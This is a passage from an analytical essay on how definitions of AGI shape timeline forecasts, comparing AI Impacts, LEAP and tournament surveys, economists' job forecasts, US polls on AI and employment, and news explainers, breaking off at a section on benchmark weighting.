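The FAOL dates are less reliable than they look. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 data and shows that forecasts for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0 percent and near 100 percent, so an average represents few respondents' views. Half of the FAOL group also gave probabilities only for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so their curves after 2073 are extrapolated. When Adamczewski reproduced the original method, the average FAOL curve reached 80 percent in 2843.

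However, the gap remains in the raw answers. Among respondents who gave the number of years until a 50 percent chance, the median was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL.

### Explaining the gap

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap. In a preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest several possible causes with different testable consequences.

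The HLMI question told people to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and the FAOL question did not. If this difference caused the gap between the forecasts, adding the clause to both questions should close it. But it could explain much of the gap only if respondents were extremely pessimistic. Among those who estimated the chance within 20 years, the median answer was 30 percent for HLMI and 2 percent for FAOL. If a disruption would rule out automation for those 20 years, respondents would have to think one about 93 percent likely to lower their estimate from 30 percent to 2 percent.

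Another possibility is that the FAOL group had been thinking about particular jobs. Before giving a date for all occupations, they gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon may remind people how much the job involves. If so, people who answer the FAOL question without first considering particular jobs should give earlier dates.

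Respondents might also have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". In that case, restricting both questions to desk work should bring the answers together, and the jobs that people named as the last to go should be mostly manual. They weren't. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare, which does involve a good deal of physical work, came third with 56, ahead of management and the arts. (AI researchers evidently think that jobs like their own will be among the hardest to automate.)

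Finally, respondents may have answered the FAOL question as though it were about adoption, despite the instruction. "Full automation of labor" does sound like a description of an economy in which nobody works. If this is the cause, FAOL dates should be close to the dates people give when someone asks them explicitly about adoption. There is some evidence that the phrase misleads careful readers, because Sarma and colleagues also describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment. (They disclose that language models drafted most of their text and that people checked it, so it is hard to know whose misreading this was.)

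The HLMI date may also be too early. In 2023, respondents as a group expected AI to have an even chance of doing *every* task in 24 years, but an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, only in 27 years. Most of the people who gave a date for every task had not been asked about the mathematical problem first, so few individuals may have contradicted themselves. But the gap suggests that some took "every task" to mean something like "every task of the usual kind".

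The disruption clause and physical work therefore seem to be the weaker explanations. The prior questions about jobs, the confusion with adoption and a loose reading of "every task" could all have contributed, but the published results don't show how much each one did. AI Impacts could learn a lot by giving some respondents both questions and asking them to explain any difference between their answers.

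Readers of the research mostly see only the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles citing the 2023 survey and found that six gave only the HLMI forecast, one gave both forecasts, and the rest gave neither. He recommends treating the two questions as versions of one and combining the answers, which gives a median of 2073. That is sensible if the respondents understood both questions to be about the same event, but otherwise the combined median is not a forecast for either event.

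The surveys give little support to the idea that economic anxiety changed the definitions. They already included the occupation question in 2016, and AI Impacts kept almost all the questions the same in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI much more familiar to the public. But survey teams have a good reason to keep their wording fixed anyway, because it lets them compare results across years.

The 2023 survey seems to be the latest published round. In July 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied to AlexChalk's forum question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon. As of January 2026, the most recent post on the AI Impacts blog was a set of answers about its survey methods.

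### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Newer forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers answers from April 20 to May 11, AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

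- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

This wording is far more specific than "most economically valuable work". It fixes the tasks, the human standard, the year and the cost, and it excludes physical work. The system has to be on sale, but employers don't have to use it. Only the required level of autonomy is unspecified.

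Even so, the institute based the question on panelists' agreement rather than on the definition alone. It asked how likely it was that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

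These years assume that the panel eventually agrees. An overall chance of 50 percent is 62.5 percent of the 80 percent, which is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50 percent in about 2057. This is approximate because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly. For LEAP, a date nearer 2057 is a better comparison with AI Impacts' 2047, since AI Impacts' method assumes that HLMI will arrive eventually.

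LEAP's experts expect AGI later than AI Impacts' respondents expect HLMI. This is surprising because LEAP's definition excludes physical work and allows the machine to cost five times as much as a person, so its AGI should arrive first. LEAP's experts had also seen three more years of rapid progress. Two differences between the surveys may explain the later date. LEAP's experts come from a wider range of professions, and they had to predict a vote, which might come some time after the technology. The forecasts don't show how much either difference matters.

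The definition is also in some doubt. A footnote in the institute's post defines the event as the first year in which a commercial system "outperforms the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". A system better than nine in ten lawyers but worse than the best one could meet the main text's definition and fail the footnote's. The footnote's definition also has no cost limit. Panelists probably read the two numbered conditions in the main text, since the institute presents those with the results, but the post doesn't explain the discrepancy.

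The restriction to non-physical work fits the idea that slow progress in robotics has narrowed definitions of AGI to desk work. Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions" and AI Impacts' "every task" did not exclude physical work.

### Tests, judges and transformations

LEAP's vote suggests that work-based wording is harder to check than it appears. No one can easily observe whether a machine has surpassed the 90th percentile of workers in every office job, so forecasters who want a firm answer often use a set of tests or appoint a judge.

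In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another over four months. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) compares their answers under different definitions. To count as "advanced AI", a single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test with adversarial questioners, answer questions well across many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median date for such a system was 2060, and the experts' was 2046.

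Another question was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI. Superforecasters gave a 20.5 percent chance that he would do so by 2050, and about a 75 percent chance by 2100. This question would be easy to settle, but the answers are partly forecasts of one philosopher's opinions.

Questions with checkable answers also tend to produce earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasting platforms have to narrow AGI to something verifiable, and narrow targets are easier to reach. The median forecast on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, under criteria that Sarma and colleagues consider less demanding than many definitions of AGI. A forecaster can still define the target by its effect on work, but limit which work counts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) limits it to software engineering at the leading AI company. It forecasts an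 "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

At the other extreme, some definitions cover the whole economy. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that ran a prize competition on the future of AI in 2022, counted AGI as developed if cheap AI systems could fully substitute for human labor, or if AI brought about a comparably profound transformation, "in economic terms or otherwise". AI that caused human extinction counted automatically, even if it didn't first cause economic growth or job losses.

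After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants about AGI in almost the same words. The median superforecaster gave it a 13 percent chance by 2070, and the median expert gave it 25 percent. The institute also asked about "transformative AI", which would count as having arrived if the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in a year. Superforecasters gave that a 3.8 percent chance by 2070.

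The superforecasters who expected "advanced AI" by 2060 thought full substitution for labor unlikely even by 2070, and explosive growth less likely still. These forecasts can be consistent, since a program could pass all four tests without being able to run a hospital. Other answers are harder to reconcile. The superforecasters gave the same 15 percent growth a 3 percent chance by 2100, which is lower than their figure for 2070. About 26 percent of them put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50 percent or more, but about 38 percent agreed with the statement that AGI would arise within 50 years, or by the end of 2072. Hadshar notes that the later survey offered no rewards for accuracy and involved no discussion, so some of the difference may come from how much thought people gave their answers.

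### What economists expect to happen to jobs

A forecast of when machines *could* do all work is a poor guide to when people will lose their jobs. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public directly about employment and growth. They described three scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030.

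In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the "moderate" one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the "rapid" one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents, writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, but the ability doesn't have to be in use.

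On average, economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4 percent chance. Without assuming any scenario, the median respondent in each of the five groups expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, above the usual medium-term forecast of 2.0 percent.

If the rapid scenario came true, economists expected growth of 3.5 percent and a fall in labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of the expected fall to AI, or around 10 million lost jobs. That would be a serious loss, but the economists still expected participation in 2050 to be almost nine-tenths of its current level, even with machines that many people would call AGI available in 2030 at the price of human labor.

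Someone with these views could reasonably give an early date for HLMI and a very late one for the end of work. The economists may be wrong, since their answers rely partly on how slowly earlier technologies spread. They were also much less certain about the rapid scenario than about the economy in general.

Karger and colleagues also found that most of the experts' disagreement came from different expectations about the economic effects of a given level of AI ability, rather than about how capable AI will become. Even if experts agreed on what AGI is and when it will arrive, most of the argument about jobs would therefore remain. People with the same forecast could also want different policies. Among economists, 71.8 percent supported retraining workers for an economy with AI and only 13.7 percent supported a job guarantee, while the general public supported both.

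### Changing one setting at a time

The surveys make it possible to see how far a forecast moves when one thing changes and the rest stays roughly the same.

| What changes | What stays the same | Earlier date | Later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | AI researchers in 2023 | 2047 (tasks) | 2116 (occupations) |
| Form of the question | HLMI, AI researchers in 2023 | 2040 (name a year for a given probability) | 2057 (name a probability for a given year) |
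| When people answered | HLMI, AI researchers | 2047 (in 2023) | 2060 (in 2022) |
| Who answered | "Advanced AI" in the 2022 tournament | 2046 (experts) | 2060 (superforecasters) |
| Who answered | LEAP's definition in 2026 | 2047 (superforecasters) | 2050 (experts) |
| Whether "never" counts | LEAP's experts in 2026 | 2050 (no) | about 2057 (yes) |
| Standard for the machine | Superforecasters from the 2022 tournament | 2060 (four tests) | well after 2070 (replacing labor) |

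The comparison between tasks and occupations is among the most reliable, because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random. It also shows the largest quantifiable effect. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the forecast by 69 years, whereas the HLMI forecast moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

Forecasts also depend on whether a survey gives a probability and asks for a year, or gives a year and asks for a probability. AI Impacts assigned respondents to one version or the other at random. Both versions defined HLMI the same way, yet one group gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years and the other within 34 years. A more exact definition of AGI would not remove this difference.

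The choice of respondents can matter about as much as the wording of the question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group in which half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90 percent expected it by 2040. Epoch AI characterizes them, in what it admits is an oversimplification, as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. Superforecasters gave later dates than experts in the tournament but slightly earlier ones in LEAP, so it isn't safe to assume that either group is always more cautious.

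Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions cause only some of the disagreement about AGI, because people with similar training who use the same definition and data still reach very different dates. The surveys support this. In LEAP, which used one detailed definition, the experts' median probability still rose only from 25 percent by 2039 to 75 percent by 2065.

None of these surveys varied the cost limit or the human standard separately, although both are prominent in LEAP's definition. The institute could give half its panel a limit of five times the cost of human labor and the other half no limit. If the two groups forecast very different dates, the experts would be expecting a period when AGI exists but costs too much for most employers to use.

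## Opinion polls, press coverage and the question of cause

If fear for jobs shifted the definition of AGI toward replacing workers, the fear should have risen before the definition changed. Opinion polls can show only roughly when the fear rose. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that comparable long-run polling on AI is rare because most surveys capture a single moment. A difference between two polls means little unless the same pollster asked the same question both times. The best such series are American, and few start before ChatGPT's release.

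### Fear for jobs, 2015 to 2026

Americans worried about losing work to machines well before ChatGPT. Rosoff (2015), in *What makes people more scared of losing jobs to tech?*, reports a YouGov survey in which 57 percent of people with incomes under $40,000 were at least a little worried that technological advances would eliminate their job, compared with 37 percent of workers with incomes over $80,000. Just over half of all respondents thought the government should favor protecting jobs over technological progress.

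There was already a good deal of economic anxiety three years before OpenAI wrote its Charter. But YouGov asked about technology in general, so a cashier worried about self-checkout machines would have counted, and it is easy to admit to being "at least a little" worried. The 57 percent figure therefore can't be compared with later figures about AI.

Gallup has the clearest before-and-after comparison for ChatGPT. *Replaced by a Machine?*, from America's New Majority Project, cites Gallup polls in which the share of US workers worried about technology replacing them rose from 15 percent in 2021 to 22 percent in 2023, several months after ChatGPT came out. The increase was proportionally large, but most workers still weren't worried.

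Three pollsters have since repeated questions about AI and jobs. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), run with Bentley University, people said whether they thought AI would reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) uses a similar question about the next twenty years. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers both the number of job opportunities and whether employed people fear for their own jobs. Pew also has a longer series on general feelings about AI, in which people say whether its increased use in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both (Pew Research Center, 2026).

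| Question | Latest sample | Results |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 3,488 adults, June 2026 | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (2026) |
| AI will reduce US jobs within 10 years (Gallup) | 3,270 adults, May 2026 | 75% (before 2025), 73% (2025), 79% (2026) |
| AI will lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years (Pew Research Center) | 3,488 adults, June 2026 | 64% (2024), 71% (2026) |
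| AI is likely to reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 1,397 adults, March 2026 | 56% (April 2025), 70% (March 2026) |
| Concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 800 employed adults, March 2026 | 21% (April 2025), 30% (March 2026) |

General unease and the expectation of job losses rose at different times. Unease jumped by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became famous, and has hardly moved since. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar rise in Switzerland, where about 1,500 people in early 2022 and about 1,500 others in the summer of 2023 answered the same questionnaire on the use of AI in several kinds of decision. The share of answers that called AI use "not acceptable at all" rose from 23 to 30 percent, and support for leaving decisions entirely to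 humans rose from 18 to 26 percent. Neither survey measured fear for jobs, though Pew notes that job loss was already one of the main reasons for Americans' concern in 2021.

The expectation that AI will reduce the number of jobs rose later. Gallup's figure fell slightly in 2025, then rose 6 points in a year. Quinnipiac's rose 14 points in eleven months. Pew asked its question only in 2024 and 2026, so its 7-point rise could have happened at any time in between, but it is consistent with the other two. As far as these polls can date it, most of the recent increase came after the spring of 2025. There wasn't much room for the figure to grow, because three-quarters of the public already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

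People can expect job losses without fearing them. Nilsson expected machines to take over most jobs, and for a long time he was delighted by the idea. Quinnipiac's question to workers about their own jobs comes closer to measuring economic anxiety. In March 2026, 70 percent of adults expected fewer job opportunities, but 30 percent of workers were at least somewhat concerned about their own job, and nearly half weren't concerned at all. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, observed that people seem more willing to predict a tougher labor market than to imagine themselves losing out in it.

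In Quinnipiac's poll, white-collar workers were about as likely as blue-collar workers to expect fewer opportunities (71 and 73 percent, a difference well within the margin of error), even though they do the kind of work that language models are best at. Age made more difference. Among adults under 30, the share expecting job losses rose from 61 to 73 percent in Pew's surveys between 2024 and 2026, and from 62 to 75 percent in Gallup's between 2025 and 2026.

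YouGov's results for young people were different. In its May 2026 survey of 2,064 adults for CBS News (2026), a majority expected AI to take away US jobs, but younger people were less likely to say so. That month YouGov (2026) also found that 64 percent of adults under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 79 percent of those 65 and older. YouGov surveys people who signed up for its panel, whereas Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac recruit people at random. This could explain some of the discrepancy, though the questions also differed.

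Some poll questions blur the distinction between feasibility and adoption. YouGov asks Americans twice a year how worried they are that their type of work "could be automated within your lifetime". Someone who thinks a machine could do the job, but that no employer would ever buy one, might reasonably answer that they are worried or that they are not. Pew's question about what AI "will lead to" is about adoption, so it measures something different from the feasibility forecasts that AI Impacts collects from researchers.

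Fear for jobs extends beyond the United States. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a Pew survey of 37 countries that also found pessimism about economic inequality. Still, *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (Ipsos, 2026) shows that Americans are more pessimistic about AI's effect on the job market than people in most of the 32 countries it covers. If economic anxiety influences how people define AGI, the effect should be relatively easy to find in the United States.

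### Jobs compared with human survival

Anyone who thinks economic anxiety changed the meaning of AGI has to separate that anxiety from other fears about AI, which are widespread. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five recent surveys, all based on random samples. People with a negative view of AI outnumbered those with a positive one in every survey, although the margins depended on the answers offered. Pew and Gallup included a middle option, and only 9 percent of people chose the positive answer in each. Quinnipiac offered no middle option, and 34 percent said AI would do more good than harm, while 55 percent expected more harm.

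Roser also cites a question from the September edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026): "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" The headline result was that 38 percent of Americans were very concerned and another 35 percent somewhat concerned. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

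In March, 10 percent of workers had told the same pollster they were very concerned about AI making their own job obsolete. That level of concern about human survival was almost four times as common. The comparison is a little unfair, because a threat to everyone's survival includes one's own, while most people who expect job losses expect others to suffer them. The phrase "could potentially" also makes it easy to express concern. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent could truthfully answer "very concerned", so the 73 percent shouldn't be read as a forecast.

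Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll of 2,140 adults conducted by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC from September 24 to 28, 2026. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

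The same person can fear both losing work to AI and being killed by it. In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, says his main concern is losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks running the interstate day and night. He then brings up the *Terminator* films, in which robots come back and kill everybody.

Both fears have also become more common on the political left. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI might end humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61 percent and 44 percent. A September 2026 Pew report that Roser cites found that Democrats had become more worried than Republicans about AI's impact on jobs. If the same people came to hold both fears over the same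 few years, it is hard to attribute any change in the meaning of AGI to either fear alone.

Fear for jobs and fear of extinction would probably change the meaning of AGI in different ways. People worried about employment have a reason to think of AGI as a machine that can do their job, while people worried about extinction have more reason to think of it as a machine much smarter than they are. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now use the term in this second sense. The limited evidence from polls and press coverage suggests that fear of extinction explains this shift better than fear for jobs does.

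### What the public means by AGI

No pollster seems to have asked a representative sample of people what they think AGI means. This is a serious gap, since the hypothesis is partly about how the public understands the term. The closest substitute may be a regular YouGov question, which Our World in Data also tracks, about whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. The answers show how many people expect superhuman machines, but not whether they would call those machines AGI.

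Pollsters sometimes define AI for their respondents, usually by reference to human tasks. According to Roser, Pew introduced its 2021 question by describing AI programs as designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognizing speech or pictures. Quinnipiac's 2026 introduction is similar, but its examples are creating text and images and making decisions. Gallup asks people whether AI is better or worse than a person at tasks such as driving a car and giving medical advice.

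None of these descriptions is a definition of AGI, and the pollsters probably only wanted to make an unfamiliar subject clear. But respondents who have just read that AI does what humans typically do may find it easier to think about jobs when they answer the next question. Pew was already using this kind of description in 2021, before either of the increases in its figures, so the increases can't have caused it.

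### How news explainers define AGI

Most people who learn about AGI do so from the news. Scientific American's 2024 explainer *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* gives several competing definitions. It quotes the OpenAI Charter's phrase about economically valuable work, describes Google DeepMind's levels, and cites the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction of machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". A reader could find the beginnings of both a cognitive and a work-based definition in Minsky's list.

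The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave Scientific American an explanation of how the definition of AGI narrowed. Researchers noticed that machines were good at many things people find hard, such as complex mathematics, but bad at things people find easy, such as folding laundry, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Once it was clear that robots would keep struggling with physical objects, common definitions of AGI stopped including physical tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer connected to the internet.

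Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) gives nearly the same history and adds a final step. According to the article, AGI at first meant a computer that could do any human task, including making coffee or fixing a car. As robotics lagged, most of the field narrowed this to tasks done at a computer, and "more recently" to most of the economically valuable ones, such as coding and writing accurate prose.

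The chronology in Science News has problems. It dates the term AGI to the middle of the twentieth century, about forty years before the first recorded use in 1997. OpenAI published its phrase about economically valuable work in 2018, well before the recent boom, and didn't restrict it to work done on computers. Science News may still be right about when the phrase became a common way to explain AGI, because a definition can be on a company's website for years before most journalists have a reason to quote it.

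Both explainers attribute the narrowing to slow progress in robotics, and neither mentions public fear for jobs as a cause. Slow progress in robotics is a good explanation for dropping physical tasks, but it doesn't explain keeping only tasks with economic value, because a chatbot can just as easily do tasks without it, such as consoling a friend. One possible reason is OpenAI's prominence, and another is that journalists expect readers to care about work. Science News opens with a list of what developers say AGI would do, starting with replacing human workers.

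By September 2026, Musser's explainer was mainly about generality and superhuman ability. Musser notes that the two are independent, because a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Musser also writes that the term AGI has "fanned fears of human displacement". If so, the term increased the fear, which is the reverse of what the hypothesis proposes.

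These three articles from two science magazines can show that journalists had several definitions to choose from, but not which one most readers encountered.

### What studies of news coverage have counted

Computer analysis of large collections of news articles could answer that question, but researchers have mostly used it to study AI in general. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analyzed 371,312 newspaper articles published between January 2018 and June 2024 and about 1.4 million posts by verified Twitter accounts. From each article, they kept only the text within two sentences of a term such as "artificial intelligence" or "chatbot". They represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways, and grouped the lists to find recurring topics. They also conducted 30 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 27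 in 2023 to learn how people use such topics to make sense of AI.

Anthis and colleagues identified three main debates. The first, about method, is whether people design AI from the top down or let its abilities emerge from large amounts of computation. The second, about mind, is whether an AI system is a tool or something more like a humanlike coworker or companion. The third is about morality, particularly whether to slow down AI development or speed it up. Jobs can come into the second and third debates, but none of the three is organized around employment. This is evidence against the idea that public discussion of AI had become mainly about job losses by mid-2024, but it is mild because the researchers were looking for broad patterns instead of tracking job automation in particular.

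*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) focuses on the AI risks described in 31,252 online articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o identified about two-thirds of the articles as describing some effect of AI, summarized the negative effects, and sorted them into the categories of an existing list of AI risks.

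The most common category was "Socioeconomic & Environmental" risks, which is too broad to show that journalists were preoccupied with jobs. An article about the electricity use of data centers could also fall into it. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5 percent of the articles they wanted, partly because many were behind paywalls. Their sample therefore probably underrepresents financial newspapers, whose readers may see more about AI and employment than most people do.

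Left-leaning American outlets gave the most prominence to socioeconomic and environmental risks, while right-leaning ones gave more prominence to malicious uses of AI. Indian and Israeli outlets covered socioeconomic and environmental risks much less than outlets in the other four countries did. If economic anxiety leads journalists to define AGI by the work it can replace, such definitions should be more common in left-leaning American outlets than in right-leaning ones, and less common in India and Israel than in the other four countries.

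Fear of losing control of AI has a long history in the press too. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2017 analysis by Fast and Horvitz of 30 years of *New York Times* coverage, published before ChatGPT and the Charter. It found growing concern about loss of control alongside hope that AI would improve health care. Extinction and loss of control were therefore not new themes that replaced jobs after 2022, nor did jobs replace them as a new theme.

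The two recent studies don't cover articles from 2025 or 2026, when polls showed the clearest rise in people expecting job losses. Neither study was designed to count how journalists define AGI.

### Executives' warnings and companies' replies

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Clark had already given Congress several forecasts of mass job losses in 2018, but this one came from the head of a leading AI company and had a short timeline.

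Other executives soon made similar predictions. In June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees that he expected AI to reduce the company's corporate workforce over the next few years. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that AI would replace half of all white-collar workers in the United States. Huang of NVIDIA publicly disagreed with Amodei.

Amodei's warning came between Quinnipiac's polls of April 2025 and March 2026. The share of Americans expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 percent between those polls. The executives' warnings may well have contributed to the increase, but AI also improved a great deal in those eleven months, and many more people used it. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 percent. Some of them may have started to worry because they saw it do part of their job.

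The warnings also show that an executive can frighten people about their jobs without mentioning AGI. Amodei avoids the term, and his forecast was that half of entry-level office jobs may disappear within a specific period. That can frighten workers whether or not they know if the machine responsible is generally intelligent.

Companies have responded to concern about jobs with research, training and policy ideas. In February 2025 Anthropic began publishing its Economic Index, which tracks the tasks people use its models for. In June it started a program to fund research on AI's economic effects and develop policy proposals. In September 2025 OpenAI announced a platform to match workers with employers and a plan to certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030. In his principles of April 2026, Altman raised the possibility of "new economic models".

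Public fear probably doesn't explain all of these responses, because the dates don't quite fit. Anthropic's index predates both Amodei's warning and the latest rise in the polls. Anthropic also has its own reasons to study mass unemployment, since its chief executive predicts it. None of the responses required a new definition of AGI. If public fear did influence these companies, the effect is easier to see in their economic programs than in their descriptions of AGI.

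### The dates side by side

The table compares the polls with the main definitions that earlier sections described.

| Period | Fear in the polls | Definitions of AGI or its substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 to 2018 | Worry about technology and jobs is common by 2015 | Gubrud, Nilsson and OpenAI's Charter all refer to work |
| 2023 | General unease about AI jumps, and more workers fear replacement than in 2021 | OpenAI writes of systems "generally smarter than humans"; Google DeepMind grades cognitive ability |
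| 2024 to spring 2025 | General unease is steady, and Gallup's figure for expected job losses dips slightly | Amodei describes "powerful AI", much of it a scientific workforce |
| Spring 2025 to mid-2026 | Expectation of job losses rises in Gallup's and Quinnipiac's polls | OpenAI aims for an automated researcher; Hendrycks and colleagues propose a cognitive score; a panel of experts uses a detailed work-based definition |
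| Autumn 2026 | Most adults think AI is developing too fast and are concerned about human survival | OpenAI's president announces the "AGI era" without a definition |

The hypothesis claims both that public fear changed what companies wrote about AGI and that it changed which existing definitions the public and the press adopted. The dates affect these two claims differently.

Public fear probably did not push companies' definitions of AGI toward work. If it had, work should have become more prominent in those definitions in 2023, when general unease jumped, or in 2025 and 2026, when more people came to expect job losses. Instead, OpenAI's 2023 definition left out work, and its later target concerned research. Google DeepMind faced the same worried public and kept a cognitive definition throughout. The best counterexample is GDPval, the test of professional tasks that OpenAI introduced in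 2025, but OpenAI presented it as a way to measure models and did not use it to redefine AGI.

A weaker version of this claim is still possible, because the 2015 poll shows that fear of automation was common before the Charter. That fear could have influenced the phrase "economically valuable work", though Clark's 2018 testimony about job losses didn't connect the two. It was also widespread enough to have influenced every AI company, but only some of them defined AGI by work.

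Fear might instead have pushed companies away from work-based language, as it may have when Musk helped choose OpenAI's name. OpenAI's change of wording in early 2023 would fit this explanation, but Pew's annual figures can't show whether public unease had risen by then. ChatGPT's success also gave the company many other reasons to rewrite its plans.

The claim about the public and the press is more plausible because the Charter's wording had been available since 2018, so nobody needed to invent a new definition. As people became more worried about work, journalists could have found that wording more relevant than a definition based on learning or reasoning, and readers could have found it easier to remember. Science News describes a recent move toward defining AGI by economically valuable tasks, which is consistent with this.

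It is also consistent with simpler explanations. After ChatGPT, OpenAI was the most famous AI company in the world, and a reporter who needed a definition of AGI would naturally look for the one on its website. The Charter's definition is short enough to quote, whereas using the one from Hendrycks and colleagues means explaining ten abilities and a scoring rule. Scientific American was quoting the Charter by 2024, before the rise in expected job losses that Gallup and Quinnipiac recorded. The earlier jump in general unease did precede that coverage, but so did the release of ChatGPT, which could have caused both the unease and the interest in OpenAI's definition.

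Companies' statements could also influence the public's fear. Anthis and colleagues cite research showing that public opinion often depends on how elites frame an issue. Fear and the work-based definition could then spread together without the fear causing the definition to spread.

Researchers could test this with news archives like the one Anthis and colleagues assembled, extended to 2026. They could find each article that explains AGI, record whether the explanation is about work, mental ability, research or superhuman intelligence, and compare the yearly totals with the polls. If economic anxiety matters, work-based explanations should become more common after fear rises, particularly in the outlets and countries where journalists write most about economic risks. If OpenAI's fame matters more, work-based explanations should increase when the company is in the news, regardless of what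 people fear.

An experiment could test the effect on the public more directly. Researchers would randomly assign people to read a news story about either layoffs blamed on AI or AI proving theorems, then ask them to explain in their own words what AGI is. If those who read about layoffs mentioned jobs much more often, it would show that fear for jobs can change what people take the term to mean, at least briefly.

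## Benchmarks and labor statistics as measures of AGI

People can fear losing their jobs to AI whether or not AI can do those jobs. To find out whether AI outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work", as OpenAI's Charter requires, someone would need a list of the tasks people do for money, a result for AI on each task, and a weight for how much each task matters. The share of work that AI can do, S, is then a weighted sum:

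S = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Each *a* is 1 if AI outperforms people at a task and 0 if it doesn't. Each *w* is a task's share of the value of all work, so the weights add to 1. "Most" means S is greater than one half.

Benchmarks, which are standardized tests for AI, can supply the values of *a*. The weights have to come from wage and employment data, which change when machines take over work.

### The weighting problem

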